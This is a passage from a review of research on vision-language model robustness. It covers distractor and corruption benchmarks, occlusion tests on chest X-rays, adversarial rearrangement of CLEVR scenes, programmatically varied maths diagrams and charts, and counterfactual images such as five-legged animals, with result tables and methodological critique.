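| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92.1% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 90.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 88.1% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 85.6% |
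| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 85.2% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 95.6% |

All ten models lost accuracy, and every reasoning version lost more than its base model. OpenVLThinker, MM-Eureka and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking beat their base models on the original images but fell behind them when the distractors were added. Some of the differences involve few questions. The drop was 6 questions for Qwen3-VL-8B, 20 for its reasoning version and 65 for OpenVLThinker.

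Distract-Bench relies on human checking and has no control edit, so its figures combine the effect of the distractors with any effect of the redrawing. Qwen3-VL-8B's small drop in performance suggests that the generator did not ruin many of the pictures, although a weaker model might be more sensitive to slight damage. The comparison between base and reasoning models is more reliable, because both were tested on the same edited images.

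The problems are also much easier than the benchmarks they came from. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80% on the unedited versions of the 506 problems, but only 25% on MathVision, 53% on MMMU and 68–71% on MathVista. None of the four requirements concerns difficulty, so the reason is unclear. If the selection favoured problems that models had already got right, scores would tend to fall on a second attempt, even without distractors.

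### How distractors differ from blur and noise

To test whether distractors are just another form of image degradation, Sun and colleagues applied 20 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to eight benchmarks with about 15,000 questions. Reasoning models were about as robust as their base models. Averaged over the benchmarks, relative robustness was 85.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and between 83.2% and 86.3% for its five reasoning versions.

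They then tested the corruptions on the same 506 problems they had used for the distractors. The table gives averages over the six pairs of base and reasoning models. A positive gap means the base model held up better.

| Comparison within pairs | Corruptions | Distractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in relative robustness | −1.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Gap in retention | −0.3 points | +5.9 points |
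| Agreement on which answers survive | 84.5% | 82.3% |
| Overlap of new errors | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The overlap for a pair of models is the number of questions that both newly got wrong, divided by the number that at least one newly got wrong. It tended to be higher for corruptions than for distractors. One plausible explanation is that reasoning training changes how a model uses visual information more than how well it extracts that information.

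The contrast is real but weaker than the paper suggests. Agreement between the paired models hardly changed. Excluding R1-OneVision reduces the average gap in retention from 5.9 to 4.2 points. Five of the six pairs also share the base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a lucky run by that model would have widened the gap in all five. The Qwen3-VL results point in the same direction, but they come from a single pair.

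### Distractors in the written reasoning

Sun and colleagues propose two measures of how often a model's written answers mention a distractor. The distraction reference rate is the share of all answers that mention the distractor. The harmful reference rate is the share of all answers that mention it and are wrong.

The distractor was mentioned in 19.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers and in 19.0–31.4% of its reasoning versions' answers. Harmful references rose from 8.9% in the base model to between 9.9% and 15.2% in the reasoning versions. In every model, mentions were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. For GPT-5, 53% of wrong answers mentioned the distractor, compared with 9% of right ones.

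"Harmful" is too strong a word for the second measure, because it includes questions that the model would have got wrong without the distractor. GPT-5's harmful reference rate was 11.3%, but distractors lowered its accuracy by only 3.6 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 8.3% and 1.2 points. A model may also mention a distractor because the question is hard and it is searching for anything useful, and longer answers have more room to mention everything in the picture. The measures show that models mention distractors in some wrong answers, but not that the distractors caused the errors.

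### Idis and the counting of attributes

Idis uses a much simpler task, which makes the written reasoning easier to analyse. Each picture shows a main object, and the model has to classify it into one of nine categories, such as bird, fish or vehicle. Bae and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to add one to four objects to each of 4,050 photographs. For a picture of a bird, an added birdcage is aligned, a tyre is conflicting and an umbrella is irrelevant.

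In tests of four open reasoning VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters, conflicting objects lowered accuracy most, irrelevant objects lowered it less, and aligned objects had little effect. The same generator produced all three kinds at the same resolution, so the aligned objects serve as a partial control for the effects of editing.

Longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy in every condition. Models probably write more about pictures they find difficult, so this does not show that the extra length lowered accuracy. More surprisingly, adding distractors lowered accuracy without lengthening the reasoning. Irrelevant sentences in text problems do make language models write more, so visual and textual distractors seem to work differently.

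To explain the result, Bae and colleagues had another language model pick out every phrase in the reasoning that described an object or a feature, and assign it to a category. They calculated

distractor attribute ratio = distractor phrases / all such phrases.

Adding more objects left the total number of phrases about the same but increased the distractors' share of them. This share also grew with the area the distractors covered. Models were right more than 97% of the time when the share was below 20%, and almost never when it was above 50%. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly identified a ray as a fish. When a tyre was added beside the ray, the model described the animal as a sea slug, noted that the tyre was more prominent and answered "vehicle".

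Part of this relationship is built into the measure. Category names count as phrases, so a model that has already settled on "vehicle" and repeats the word raises its ratio. To test whether the phrases affect the answer, the team let a model finish its reasoning and then blocked its final answer from attending to some of them. Accuracy rose when they blocked phrases about distractors and fell when they blocked phrases about the target. The final answer therefore draws on what the model wrote, although the block cannot remove information that has already spread to other words.

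Bae and colleagues then told the models to identify the main object first and to reason only from its own features. Accuracy rose by 0.5–1.2 points on Idis and by 1.8–4.0 points on Waterbirds, while distractors made up a smaller share of the phrases. They present this as a check on their explanation, and it is a weak remedy. On Idis, the new prompt also warned the models not to assume that the most dominant object was the main one. This clarified an ambiguous question, which could account for some of the gain.

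### Unrelated pictures and misleading hints

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, built I-ScienceQA, a set of 8,100 school science questions, by adding an unrelated picture or distracting text without editing the original images. An image generator made the added pictures, which showed landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects. In two of the four conditions, the original question had no picture or no hint, so the distractor was the only picture or hint.

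In those conditions, an unrelated picture lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across 15 models, and a misleading or irrelevant hint lowered it by 5.1 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that text generally distracts models more than images do, but that may hold only for questions that can be answered without a picture. When they repeated the test on RealWorldQA, which asks about real scenes, Qwen2-VL fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with extra text and to 57.0% with an extra image. LLaVA also lost more accuracy with an extra image than with extra text, while GPT-4o lost about three points with each.

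The text also differs from the distractors in Distract-Bench because some of the hints are false, such as a statement that the Earth is flat. Hints that contradicted the facts hurt the reasoning model VL-Rethinker most, while complete non sequiturs had no effect on it. Like a true but irrelevant statement, a false hint tests whether a model can choose its evidence, but it also tests whether the model trusts the user.

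Some models apparently improved when an unrelated picture appeared next to the real one. MM-Eureka gained 6.6 points and VL-Rethinker 6.2. An irrelevant landscape can't supply the answer to a science question, so something else about the input probably changed too. Reasoning training doesn't explain the gains, because the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B also gained 6.6. A control with a blank second picture would have helped find the cause.

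The effect of a prompt telling models to ignore irrelevant information is just as hard to interpret. It raised the smallest Qwen2-VL model's score from 63.3% to 73.8% on questions with an added picture. But that model had also scored 63.3% without the picture, so the picture had not lowered its score in the first place. The 7-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower with the prompt. Liu and colleagues also trained two models on part of the benchmark, which raised LLaVA-7B's score from 51.5% to 64.6% on questions with an added picture. Practice on science questions could have produced much of that improvement.

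Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, gave three open VLMs a target image among several distractor images. Accuracy fell even when the models correctly identified which image the question was about. By cutting connections inside Qwen2.5-VL, they traced part of the interference to its middle layers, where information from the distractors passes into the representation of the text. Training the model to give similar answers with and without distractors raised its accuracy with five distractors by an average of 16 points over five benchmarks, without reducing its accuracy on single images.

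### Corruption benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks are easier to build, because software can apply the same blur to any image. In VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues separate corruptions that vary in severity from changes that are either present or absent, such as a watermark or a border. They mainly find that current VLMs are especially sensitive to geometric changes and to resampling (recalculating an image's pixels at a new size), both of which can leave the image easy for a person to read.

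Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, apply blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation to chemistry and maths questions at increasing strength. Models with high scores on clean images were not reliably more robust. Their summary score gives equal weight to the relative loss of accuracy, the change in how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the loss of variety in its answers, and a weighted share of right answers that turn wrong. Two models can therefore get the same score for different reasons, so the loss of accuracy alone is easier to interpret. Cropping also needs care, because removing a label from a diagram may remove the answer.

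### Covering parts of a chest X-ray

Chest X-rays often show several diseases, so a change to the image can be relevant to one finding in a radiology report and irrelevant to another. A model that writes a report may also infer one disease from another. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) took two collections of X-rays with boxes drawn around the findings, covered selected boxes, and compared the reports that eight VLMs wrote before and after.

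They test for two failures. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a disease after they cover the evidence for it. In a contextual shortcut, the model stops reporting a disease whose evidence is fully visible because they have covered a different disease. Covering the different disease is an answer-preserving change for the first one, which can still be seen. Failure rates varied a lot with the model and the dataset, and the models that wrote the best reports by the usual measures were not always the ones that relied on the right part of the image.

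Using a contextual shortcut can be medically reasonable, because one disease can make another more likely. Covering part of an image may also affect a model's answer, regardless of what is covered. The audit *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) controls for this by covering an irrelevant region as well as the relevant one.

### Does writing out the reasoning help?

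In Distract-Bench, models with reasoning training performed worse with distractors than their base models. Bae and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds. Reasoning models did substantially worse than ordinary ones on birds whose backgrounds didn't match their usual habitat, and as well or better on the rest. The results from I-ScienceQA are less clear. An added hint lowered MM-Eureka's score by 6.7 points and the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 7.0, a negligible difference, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was among the most robust models.

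None of this isolates the effect of the writing. A reasoning VLM is trained differently from its base model, and Sun and colleagues did not limit how much either kind wrote. A better test would hold the model fixed and vary how much it writes. Gurram and colleagues came close to this when they ran three recent commercial models at their highest reasoning settings. The models still reported more than a third of the erased lesions, as they did under every other prompt, including one that urged caution. This suggests that more reasoning does not solve the problem, but their test concerns missing evidence, not distractors.

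The evidence so far shows only that several ways of training small open models to reason have made them more likely to follow a misleading detail. There is little sign that longer reasoning protects them.

### Would people make the same mistakes?

Neither Distract-Bench nor Idis reports how well people do on the edited images. Checkers who already know the distractor and the correct answer cannot easily judge whether the distractor would have fooled them.

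Some of these distractors might change the answer. The Distract-Bench prompt specifies bright red annotations in bold type, placed close to a relevant part of the figure. On an exam paper, a red ring around an option or an angle marked in red looks like a hint from the examiner, so it is reasonable to follow it. In Idis, the question is about the "main object", so a person who sees a large tyre next to a small sea creature could sensibly answer "vehicle".

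An error of that kind is still a problem if the model is supposed to solve the maths, but it's weak evidence of a shortcut. Researchers could find out which distractors also mislead people by showing the edited images to people who haven't seen the originals and comparing their drop in accuracy with the models'. A distractor that lowers only the models' accuracy is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

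### Have newer models closed the gap?

Distractors hurt newer models less than older ones, though this comparison covers only two model families. Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses 6.3 points, while its successor Qwen3-VL-8B, which is about the same size, loses only 1.2. GPT-4o loses 7.5 points and GPT-5 loses 3.6. Among reasoning versions, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking loses 4.0 points, compared with 8.1–12.8 for the five built on Qwen2.5-VL.

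Newer generations have replaced the Qwen and OpenAI models tested in Distract-Bench, Idis and I-ScienceQA. Many of the models in I-ScienceQA, such as LLaVA and InternVL2, were already old when the study appeared, and their results are weak evidence about current systems. The newest models in this group of studies are the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 models that Gurram and colleagues tested in late 2026. Even the best of them, Gemini 4 Argon, still reported 41% of the erased lesions. However, a model that fails to change its answer when the evidence is removed could still ignore an irrelevant addition, such as a red oval around the wrong cats.

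## Searching automatically for scene arrangements that fool a model

A fixed set of edits can miss failures that occur in only a few arrangements of a scene. If a model fails on one in 10,000 of the arrangements that leave the right answer unchanged, ten edited versions of the scene would have only about a 0.1% chance of including such a failure. A hand-designed edit, such as the red oval around the wrong kittens, also tests only for a weakness that somebody has already thought of.

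When scenes are very simple, researchers can test every arrangement. *CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) placed a single object in each cell of a nine-by-nine grid in turn, using every combination of four shapes, six colours and three surface finishes, which made 5,832 pictures. The VLMs' accuracy at recognising the object's properties depended heavily on which cell it was in, even though position was irrelevant to the questions.

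With more objects, testing every arrangement becomes impossible. If each object has 49 possible moves, a scene with ten objects has 49¹⁰ possible rearrangements, or about 8 × 10¹⁶. Mouselinos and colleagues therefore trained a second network to search for arrangements that make the model being tested fail.

### A game between two players

One player is the network under test, which answers a CLEVR question about a scene. The other player, the adversary, moves the objects but can't add, remove or recolour them. The first network then answers the same question again. The adversary receives only the answers, not the first network's internal workings or confidence.

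The stronger of two versions of the adversary takes the question and the scene graph as input. Mouselinos and colleagues first trained part of it to answer CLEVR questions, which it did with 97.6% accuracy, so that part represents how the objects relate to the question. They then added ten outputs, one for each object a scene can contain. Each output gives two probability distributions over seven bins, one for the object's horizontal shift and one for its shift in depth. The adversary samples a bin from each distribution, so each object has 49 possible moves.

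Every proposed scene has to pass two checks before the network under test sees it.

1. The question's program runs on the new scene graph and must return the same answer as before.
2. The scene must follow CLEVR's own rules. Objects must stay within the usual boundaries and a minimum distance apart, and at least 200 pixels of each must be visible.

Without the second check, the adversary fooled the network by stretching the whole scene until everything looked small, so the network classified large objects as small. Such a failure shows only that the network performs poorly on unfamiliar images.

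The adversary's reward depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The network abandons a correct answer | 1 |
| The network changes an answer that was already wrong | 0.1 |
| The network keeps its answer | −0.1 |
| The scene fails a check | −0.8 |

Training uses an actor-critic method, in which one part of the adversary (the actor) chooses the moves and another (the critic) predicts the reward. The difference between the two,

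advantage = reward received − reward predicted,

determines the update. A positive advantage makes the chosen moves more likely in similar scenes, and a negative one makes them less likely. Each game lasts a single step, so the adversary never has to plan ahead.

### One move through the loop

In an example scene, a small red sphere, a small cube and a small blue sphere sit in a row at positions −2, 0 and 2, from left to right. Asked "Is there a cube that is right of the red sphere and left of the blue sphere?", the network correctly answers "yes".

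The actor samples a shift of +1 for the box and doesn't move the spheres. The box is now at 1, still between −2 and 2, so the program returns "yes" again. The spacing is acceptable too, so the software renders the new scene and the network answers the question again.

Suppose the critic had predicted a reward of 0.2. If the network now answers "no", the adversary receives a reward of 1. The advantage is 0.8, so training makes the move more likely. If the network still answers "yes", the reward is −0.1 and the advantage is −0.3, so training makes the move less likely.

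A shift of +3 would have put the box to the right of both spheres. The program's answer would then change to "no", so the scene would fail the first check. The adversary would receive −0.8, and the picture would never reach the network.

### Averages and worst cases

Mouselinos and colleagues tested seven networks. They trained a separate adversary for each randomly chosen group of 10, 100 or 1,000 questions, with thirty runs for each group size. The table shows five of them. FiLM uses the question to adjust how it processes the image, RN compares objects in pairs, TbD assembles a small program for each question, and MDETR detects the objects that the text mentions. The fifth network is a transformer that takes the scene graph as input instead of an image.

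| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Average after the search, groups of 10 / 100 / 1,000 | Worst group of 10 | Worst group of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiLM | 96.2% | 83.9% / 89.1% / 93.8% | 100% → 48% | 96.4% → 90.8% |
| RN | 93.2% | 80.5% / 85.5% / 90.5% | 100% → 47% | 93.1% → 90.0% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 94.0% / 96.6% / 98.0% | 100% → 69% | 99.4% → 95.5% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 93.7% / 96.1% / 98.5% | 100% → 60% | 99.5% → 94.5% |
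| Scene-graph transformer | 96.8% | 89.3% / 94.7% / 95.7% | 100% → 77% | 97.2% → 95.1% |

FiLM's worst score of 48% is impossible on ten questions, but it equals the model's ordinary accuracy multiplied by 0.5. MDETR's 60% is its ordinary accuracy multiplied by 0.6. The adversary therefore seems to have overturned five correct answers out of ten for FiLM and four for MDETR in their worst runs. Read the same way, the average scores correspond to about 1.3 overturned answers in ten for FiLM and 0.6 for MDETR, so in a typical group of ten the adversary fooled MDETR once or not at all.

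The effect shrinks in larger groups because a single adversary has to learn moves that work for many different scenes and questions. The networks are no more robust on larger groups, since all the groups are random samples from the same dataset. The averages for large groups therefore probably understate how many questions have an arrangement that would fool the network. The worst cases also shrink because large groups differ less from one another by chance, so the worst of thirty large groups is closer to the average than the worst of thirty small ones.

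The results also depend on the quality of the adversary, and a network may withstand a search only because the adversary was weak. A version given the image instead of the scene graph lowered FiLM's average accuracy only to 93.6% on groups of ten and had no effect on MDETR.

### Did the networks see the objects correctly?

A network could fail because it misidentified an object after the move, or because it identified every object correctly but still drew the wrong conclusion. Mouselinos and colleagues looked for the cause in several ways.

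They first compared what some of the networks attended to before and after successful moves. In one example, FiLM seemed to count a purple cube among the spheres, which suggests a visual error. TbD built the same program both times, and its attention changed only at the last step, where some of it spread to an irrelevant grey cube. MDETR still identified all the objects correctly, so its errors probably came later. These are only a handful of examples, and attention maps don't reliably show why a network gave an answer.

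They also ran a separate object detector on the scenes. It found the same objects with the same properties before and after the moves, which shows that the objects were still recognizable, though the networks under test may have misidentified them.

The scene-graph transformer provides stronger evidence because it receives each object's exact position, colour, shape, size and material, so it cannot misperceive anything. Its accuracy still fell from 96.8% to 89.3% on groups of ten, so this network's errors must come from how it uses the information. The adversary tended to fool it by placing objects close together. Across the networks, questions about counting and whether something exists were the most vulnerable, perhaps because they often take several steps.

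### Training on rearranged scenes

Mouselinos and colleagues tried to make RN more robust by adding the adversary's scenes to its training data. Robustness improved only marginally, and accuracy on ordinary CLEVR scenes fell slightly.

They then asked how many of the possible arrangements a network must be trained on before it can handle the rest. They built small datasets in which objects could occupy any cell of a seven-by-seven grid. Two objects give 49², or 2,401, arrangements, and three give 117,649. With four objects they kept one in place, which also gives 117,649. They trained RN, FiLM and TbD on a share of the arrangements and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times with different random selections.

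All three networks needed more training examples as the number of objects rose and as the questions went from one reasoning step to two. A network that had fully learned what "left of" means should need few examples to apply it to new positions, so the result suggests that these networks learned something closer to a large table of cases. However, harder tasks usually require more data for any learner, and the experiment included no comparison with a system known to use the rule.

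### How much rare failures prove

Mouselinos and colleagues count every overturned answer as a reasoning failure, and conclude that their results cast doubt on whether networks trained purely on data can reason without exploiting biases in that data. A system that identified the objects correctly and carried out the question's program would never change its answer, so the networks must be doing something else at least some of the time.

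In a control experiment, the researchers took groups of ten questions for which the adversary had found successful moves and tried up to 5,000 random rearrangements per question, subject to the same two checks. The random search lowered FiLM's accuracy by only 0.4%, compared with 12.7% for the adversary, and did not lower TbD's or MDETR's at all.

This drop is surprisingly small. FiLM gets 3.8% of ordinary CLEVR questions wrong. If those errors depended much on where the objects are, thousands of random arrangements should have exposed many of them. The errors may depend mainly on the question and the types of object, or the reported drop may be an average over all the tries. Either way, arrangements that fool these networks are rare.

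That is evidence against a crude shortcut, such as looking for a box near the middle of the frame, because random rearrangements would soon expose it. The results fit better with networks that have learned a good approximation to the intended rule but fail on rare arrangements that only a deliberate search will find. These failures matter a great deal if someone is trying to deceive the system, but much less if scenes arise by chance.

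The claim that the moves would not fool people rests on a small study. For each of 20 items, participants saw a question and two pictures side by side and judged whether the answer was the same for both. In half the items, the rearrangement had fooled networks but left the correct answer unchanged, and participants were right 91% of the time. In the other half, the correct answer had changed, and participants were right 95% of the time.

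This is an easier task than the networks faced, because people could compare the two pictures. The adversary had also searched for arrangements that fooled the networks, not people. As with distractors, a fairer test would show the changed scenes to people who hadn't seen the originals and compare the drops in accuracy. (People get only 92.6% of ordinary CLEVR questions right, a lower score than six of the seven networks.) It would also include a search for scenes that fool people, with as many tries as the adversary had, and repeat the successful scenes to filter out careless mistakes.

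A search with thousands of tries could probably fool people too, by finding crowded scenes in which they miscount the cylinders.

### Varying diagrams and charts by program

These experiments tested networks from 2016 to 2021, all designed or trained for CLEVR. To test general-purpose VLMs, researchers have mostly used programs that generate many versions of a problem and calculate the right answer to each. This is simpler than training an adversary, and it works for any problem a program can draw.

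Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMath*, wrote 501 such programs, each for one maths question. They generated ten versions of every question by varying such things as numbers, shapes and graphs, then calculated two scores:

- average accuracy, the share of all 5,010 versions that a model answers correctly
- worst-case accuracy, the share of the 501 questions for which it answers all ten versions correctly.

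GPT-4o scored 63.7% on average but 34.7% in the worst case, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.8% and 35.3%. In one question, the model sees the graph of |x − a|, which has a sharp corner at x = a, and must decide whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. GPT-4o answered correctly when the corner was at zero, but when the program moved it, the model's answers usually still placed the corner at zero.

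Random errors also lower a worst-case score, and they lower it further as the number of versions grows. But when Zou and colleagues repeated a question, GPT-4o gave the same answer 94.1% of the time, and for 21.8% of the questions it could solve some versions but failed others on every repetition. Much of the gap between average and worst-case scores is therefore systematic.

As with CLEVR, the human comparison is incomplete. Twenty students averaged 77.3%, but they answered only two versions of each question between them, so their worst-case accuracy is unknown. If their mistakes were spread evenly and at random, they would get all ten versions right about 8% of the time (0.773¹⁰). That figure could be almost as high as the average if their mistakes were concentrated in a few hard questions.

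More recent models still have this weakness on some charts. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a VLM to turn the charts from 440 benchmark questions into plotting code, and people checked the difficult cases. They redrew each chart with its original data as a control, then drew ten versions with new data and recalculated the answers. On ChartMuseum, the hardest of the three source benchmarks when the data was new, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4% on the original charts, 71.8% on the redrawn copies and 55.4% on the versions with new data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0%, 70.4% and 54.1%. Redrawing alone did not lower either model's score. On the other two benchmarks, ChartQA and CharXiv, GPT-5.4's score with new data stayed within four points of its score on the original charts.

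Jiang and colleagues then looked at ChartMuseum questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart. With new data in the charts, the commercial models were right 57.9% of the time, gave a new wrong answer 32.7% of the time and wrongly repeated their old answer 9.4% of the time. A model that had memorised the benchmark would be expected to repeat its old answer, so such memorisation could explain less than a quarter of the errors. Some of the new charts were also harder. In one, the line peaked in a month with no label on the axis, so the model had to infer the month.

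Changing the drawing style is a purer test because it doesn't change the answer. *MathSight* (2025) tested models on university-level maths problems shown with the original diagrams, hand-drawn copies or photographs. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL gave highly consistent answers across all three versions, which the paper takes as a sign that they hardly use the images. But a model that read every version correctly would be just as consistent. Better evidence is that Qwen3-VL scored higher with the text alone than with the image added.

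In other tests, presentation seems to matter a lot. *VRIQ* (2026) contains the same types of visual puzzles in abstract and natural images. Seventeen models below the frontier averaged 26.8% on the abstract puzzles and 41.3% on the natural ones. The three frontier models from 2026 scored 55–85% on abstract figure rotation, compared with an average of 25.8% for the weaker group, but averaged only 34.6% on 3D visualisation. Every model scored below people overall.

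### Seeing and using what is there

Generated scenes also help to separate perception from reasoning in current models. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) generated geometric and physical scenes in 34 domains and asked five questions about each image, from simple observation to multi-step problems. When they added heavy grain to the images, none of the ten commercial models lost more than 6.1 points. Scores fell much more between the observation questions and the multi-step problems, from 82.8% to 52.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 80.2% to 47.3% for Claude Opus 5. Poor legibility is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, although grain tests only one kind of legibility, and an early misreading can spoil every later step.

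*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests models on objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks, with each object shown from two opposite sides. People correctly counted the blocks of every colour 93.3% of the time, while the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time. The researchers then redrew the same blocks as separate flat tiles. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.4%, and to 89.8% when they treated gold and yellow as one colour. The model can therefore count coloured squares, and its difficulty with the original task comes mostly from the 3D presentation.

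The information seems to reach the language part of the model. A small classifier trained on the visual features passed to that part got every count right for 65.0% of the objects. The paper contrasts this with the model's own 3.0%, but the classifier had been trained on 800 similar objects and the model had not. After training on the same 800, the model reached 68.6%, so much of the gap came from its lack of training on the task.

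Even then, the model did not use its new skill consistently. It identified the most common colours for only 35.0% of objects when it had the images, but for 74.2% when the researchers gave it its own counts as text. Perception alone is unlikely to explain its errors with the images, since it had often extracted the necessary counts from the same pictures.

### Searches against newer models

Several recent projects return to adversarial search, but they search over different things. *LychSim* (2026) describes an examiner that tries different camera positions around a simulated object to find where a segmentation model, which outlines objects, performs worst. *Blind Spot Navigation* (2025) uses a language model to evolve descriptions of image content and find the concepts that most often cause VLM errors. Two other systems keep the image fixed and search for difficult questions about it. *FuzzingRL*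 (2026) trains a model to write questions that maximise a VLM's failure rate, while *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) adds a third model that judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct.

These searches use richer images than CLEVR's, but the two question-writing systems lack CLEVR's main advantage, a program that computes the right answer. When another model judges the answers, the search may find questions that the judge gets wrong, and its reward encourages it to look for them. People would need to check a sample of the failures before treating the failure rate as a measurement.

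Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VICO*, return to CLEVR's scene graphs and its program check. They train a VLM together with an editor, a second VLM that rewrites the scene, after which the program calculates the new right answer. Unlike the 2022 adversary, the editor may change the answer, and it does not try to make the VLM fail every time. If p is the share of the VLM's attempts that are correct, the editor's reward is

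exp(−4(p − 0.5)²),

which is 1 when the VLM succeeds half the time and 0.37 when it always succeeds or always fails. The reason is that this kind of training learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts. The strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at one half and zero at both extremes. A perfect adversary would produce scenes that the VLM could learn nothing from.

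Starting with 2,000 CLEVR examples, the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on nine benchmarks from 63.2% to 68.4%. The same kind of training without the editor raised it to 65.4%. RN gained much less from adversarial scenes, but that experiment measured resistance to further rearrangement, whereas Lu and colleagues measured general accuracy on maths, chart and vision questions. Running the 2022 search against a VLM before and after training with the editor would show whether the method also fixes the rare failures that random testing misses.

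## Testing changes that should alter the answer

A model may use an image only to recognise the subject, then answer with what is usually true of it. For example, when asked how many legs the animal in a picture has, it might recognise a chicken and answer "two" without counting. A blind test can miss this because the model needs the picture to identify the animal. Tests of irrelevant changes cannot detect it, because the model would still correctly answer "two" if the grass or the light changed. A picture of a chicken with three legs would reveal the problem, because "two" would then be wrong.

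### Making the edit and reading the result

1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly on the original image.
2. Change only the core feature, by the smallest amount that changes the right answer. Keep the viewpoint, lighting and background the same.
3. Write down the new right answer and the answer that habit would give.
4. Check the new answer with people who haven't seen the original image.
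5. Make a control edit that leaves the right answer unchanged, such as adding a fence post beside the chicken.

The third step helps separate two kinds of error. A model that answers "two" for the three-legged chicken either relied on chickens usually having two legs or missed the extra leg, while one that answers "four" probably miscounted.

In the table, a model is stable if its answer stays correct after the irrelevant edit, and responsive if it gives the new correct answer after the relevant edit.

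| | Responsive | Unresponsive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stable** | The model probably uses the core feature | The model answers from habit or doesn't detect the change |
| **Unstable** | The model uses the core feature, but other content can override it | The model relies on an accidental cue or is guessing |

The table works best for one question at a time, because averages can hide how often a model is both stable and responsive on the same question. If a model is stable on 70% of questions and responsive on 70%, it could be both on anywhere from 40% to 70% of questions.

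### Familiar things with one detail changed

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on pictures of familiar subjects with an unfamiliar detail. To make the animal pictures, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known species and Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side, then add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept one clear picture for each of 91 animals (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five).

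They also used image generators to alter car and shoe logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They used code to draw flags with a star or stripe added or removed, chessboards with a piece missing or replaced, and game boards with one row or column too many or too few. They redrew optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong, and made grids of shapes in which one cell broke the pattern. Each picture came in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

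The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly.

| Test images | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Animals | 2.1% |
| Game boards | 2.3% |
| Logos | 6.1% |
| Flags | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |

The models averaged 17.05% over the seven tasks, and 75.7% of their answers were the ones they would give from habit. The average somewhat overstates their performance, because the illusions are yes/no questions and half of them are unaltered. The models scored 78.0% on the original illusions and 23.7% on the altered ones, and they averaged 11.4% on the other six tasks.

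The perfect score on unaltered images shows that the models know the usual facts, but not that they can count, since a model that knows dogs have four legs can answer without counting. Poor counting could therefore explain some of the errors, especially on a Go board, which normally has 19 lines in each direction. It is less likely to explain the errors on animals, where 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to point at objects and count them, got 74.4% of the animal questions right, so the extra legs were visible enough for a model to count.

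### Hints, backgrounds and tools

Instructions made little difference. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised their average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Printing the subject's name above the picture lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points.

In a test of stronger hints, Vo and colleagues showed two models a labelled animal with four legs and another with five, then warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but this gain is hard to interpret because a model that copied "five" from the example would have scored 75%. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual count fell from 97% to 13%, yet only 8.3% of its answers were correct with the hints, so defaulting to the usual count was evidently not its only problem.

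Removing the background had a larger effect. Average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of habitual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, so the background contributes to the habit. Accuracy rose by only about half as much as habitual answers fell, because other wrong answers became more common. The models probably couldn't count correctly in some of the cases where they had given the habitual answer.

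Giving o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming raised its accuracy only from 23.2% to 25.1%. It used the tools on 30% of the questions and got 52% of those right, though it may have used them on easier pictures. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduces a benchmark that avoids this selection problem by supplying the crops, zooms or boxes itself and keeping the image and question the same.

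To test whether the vision encoder detects the extra leg, Vo and colleagues trained a small classifier on the encoder's output in LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.3% of the time. The full VLM scored 49.7% because it almost always answered "four". The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

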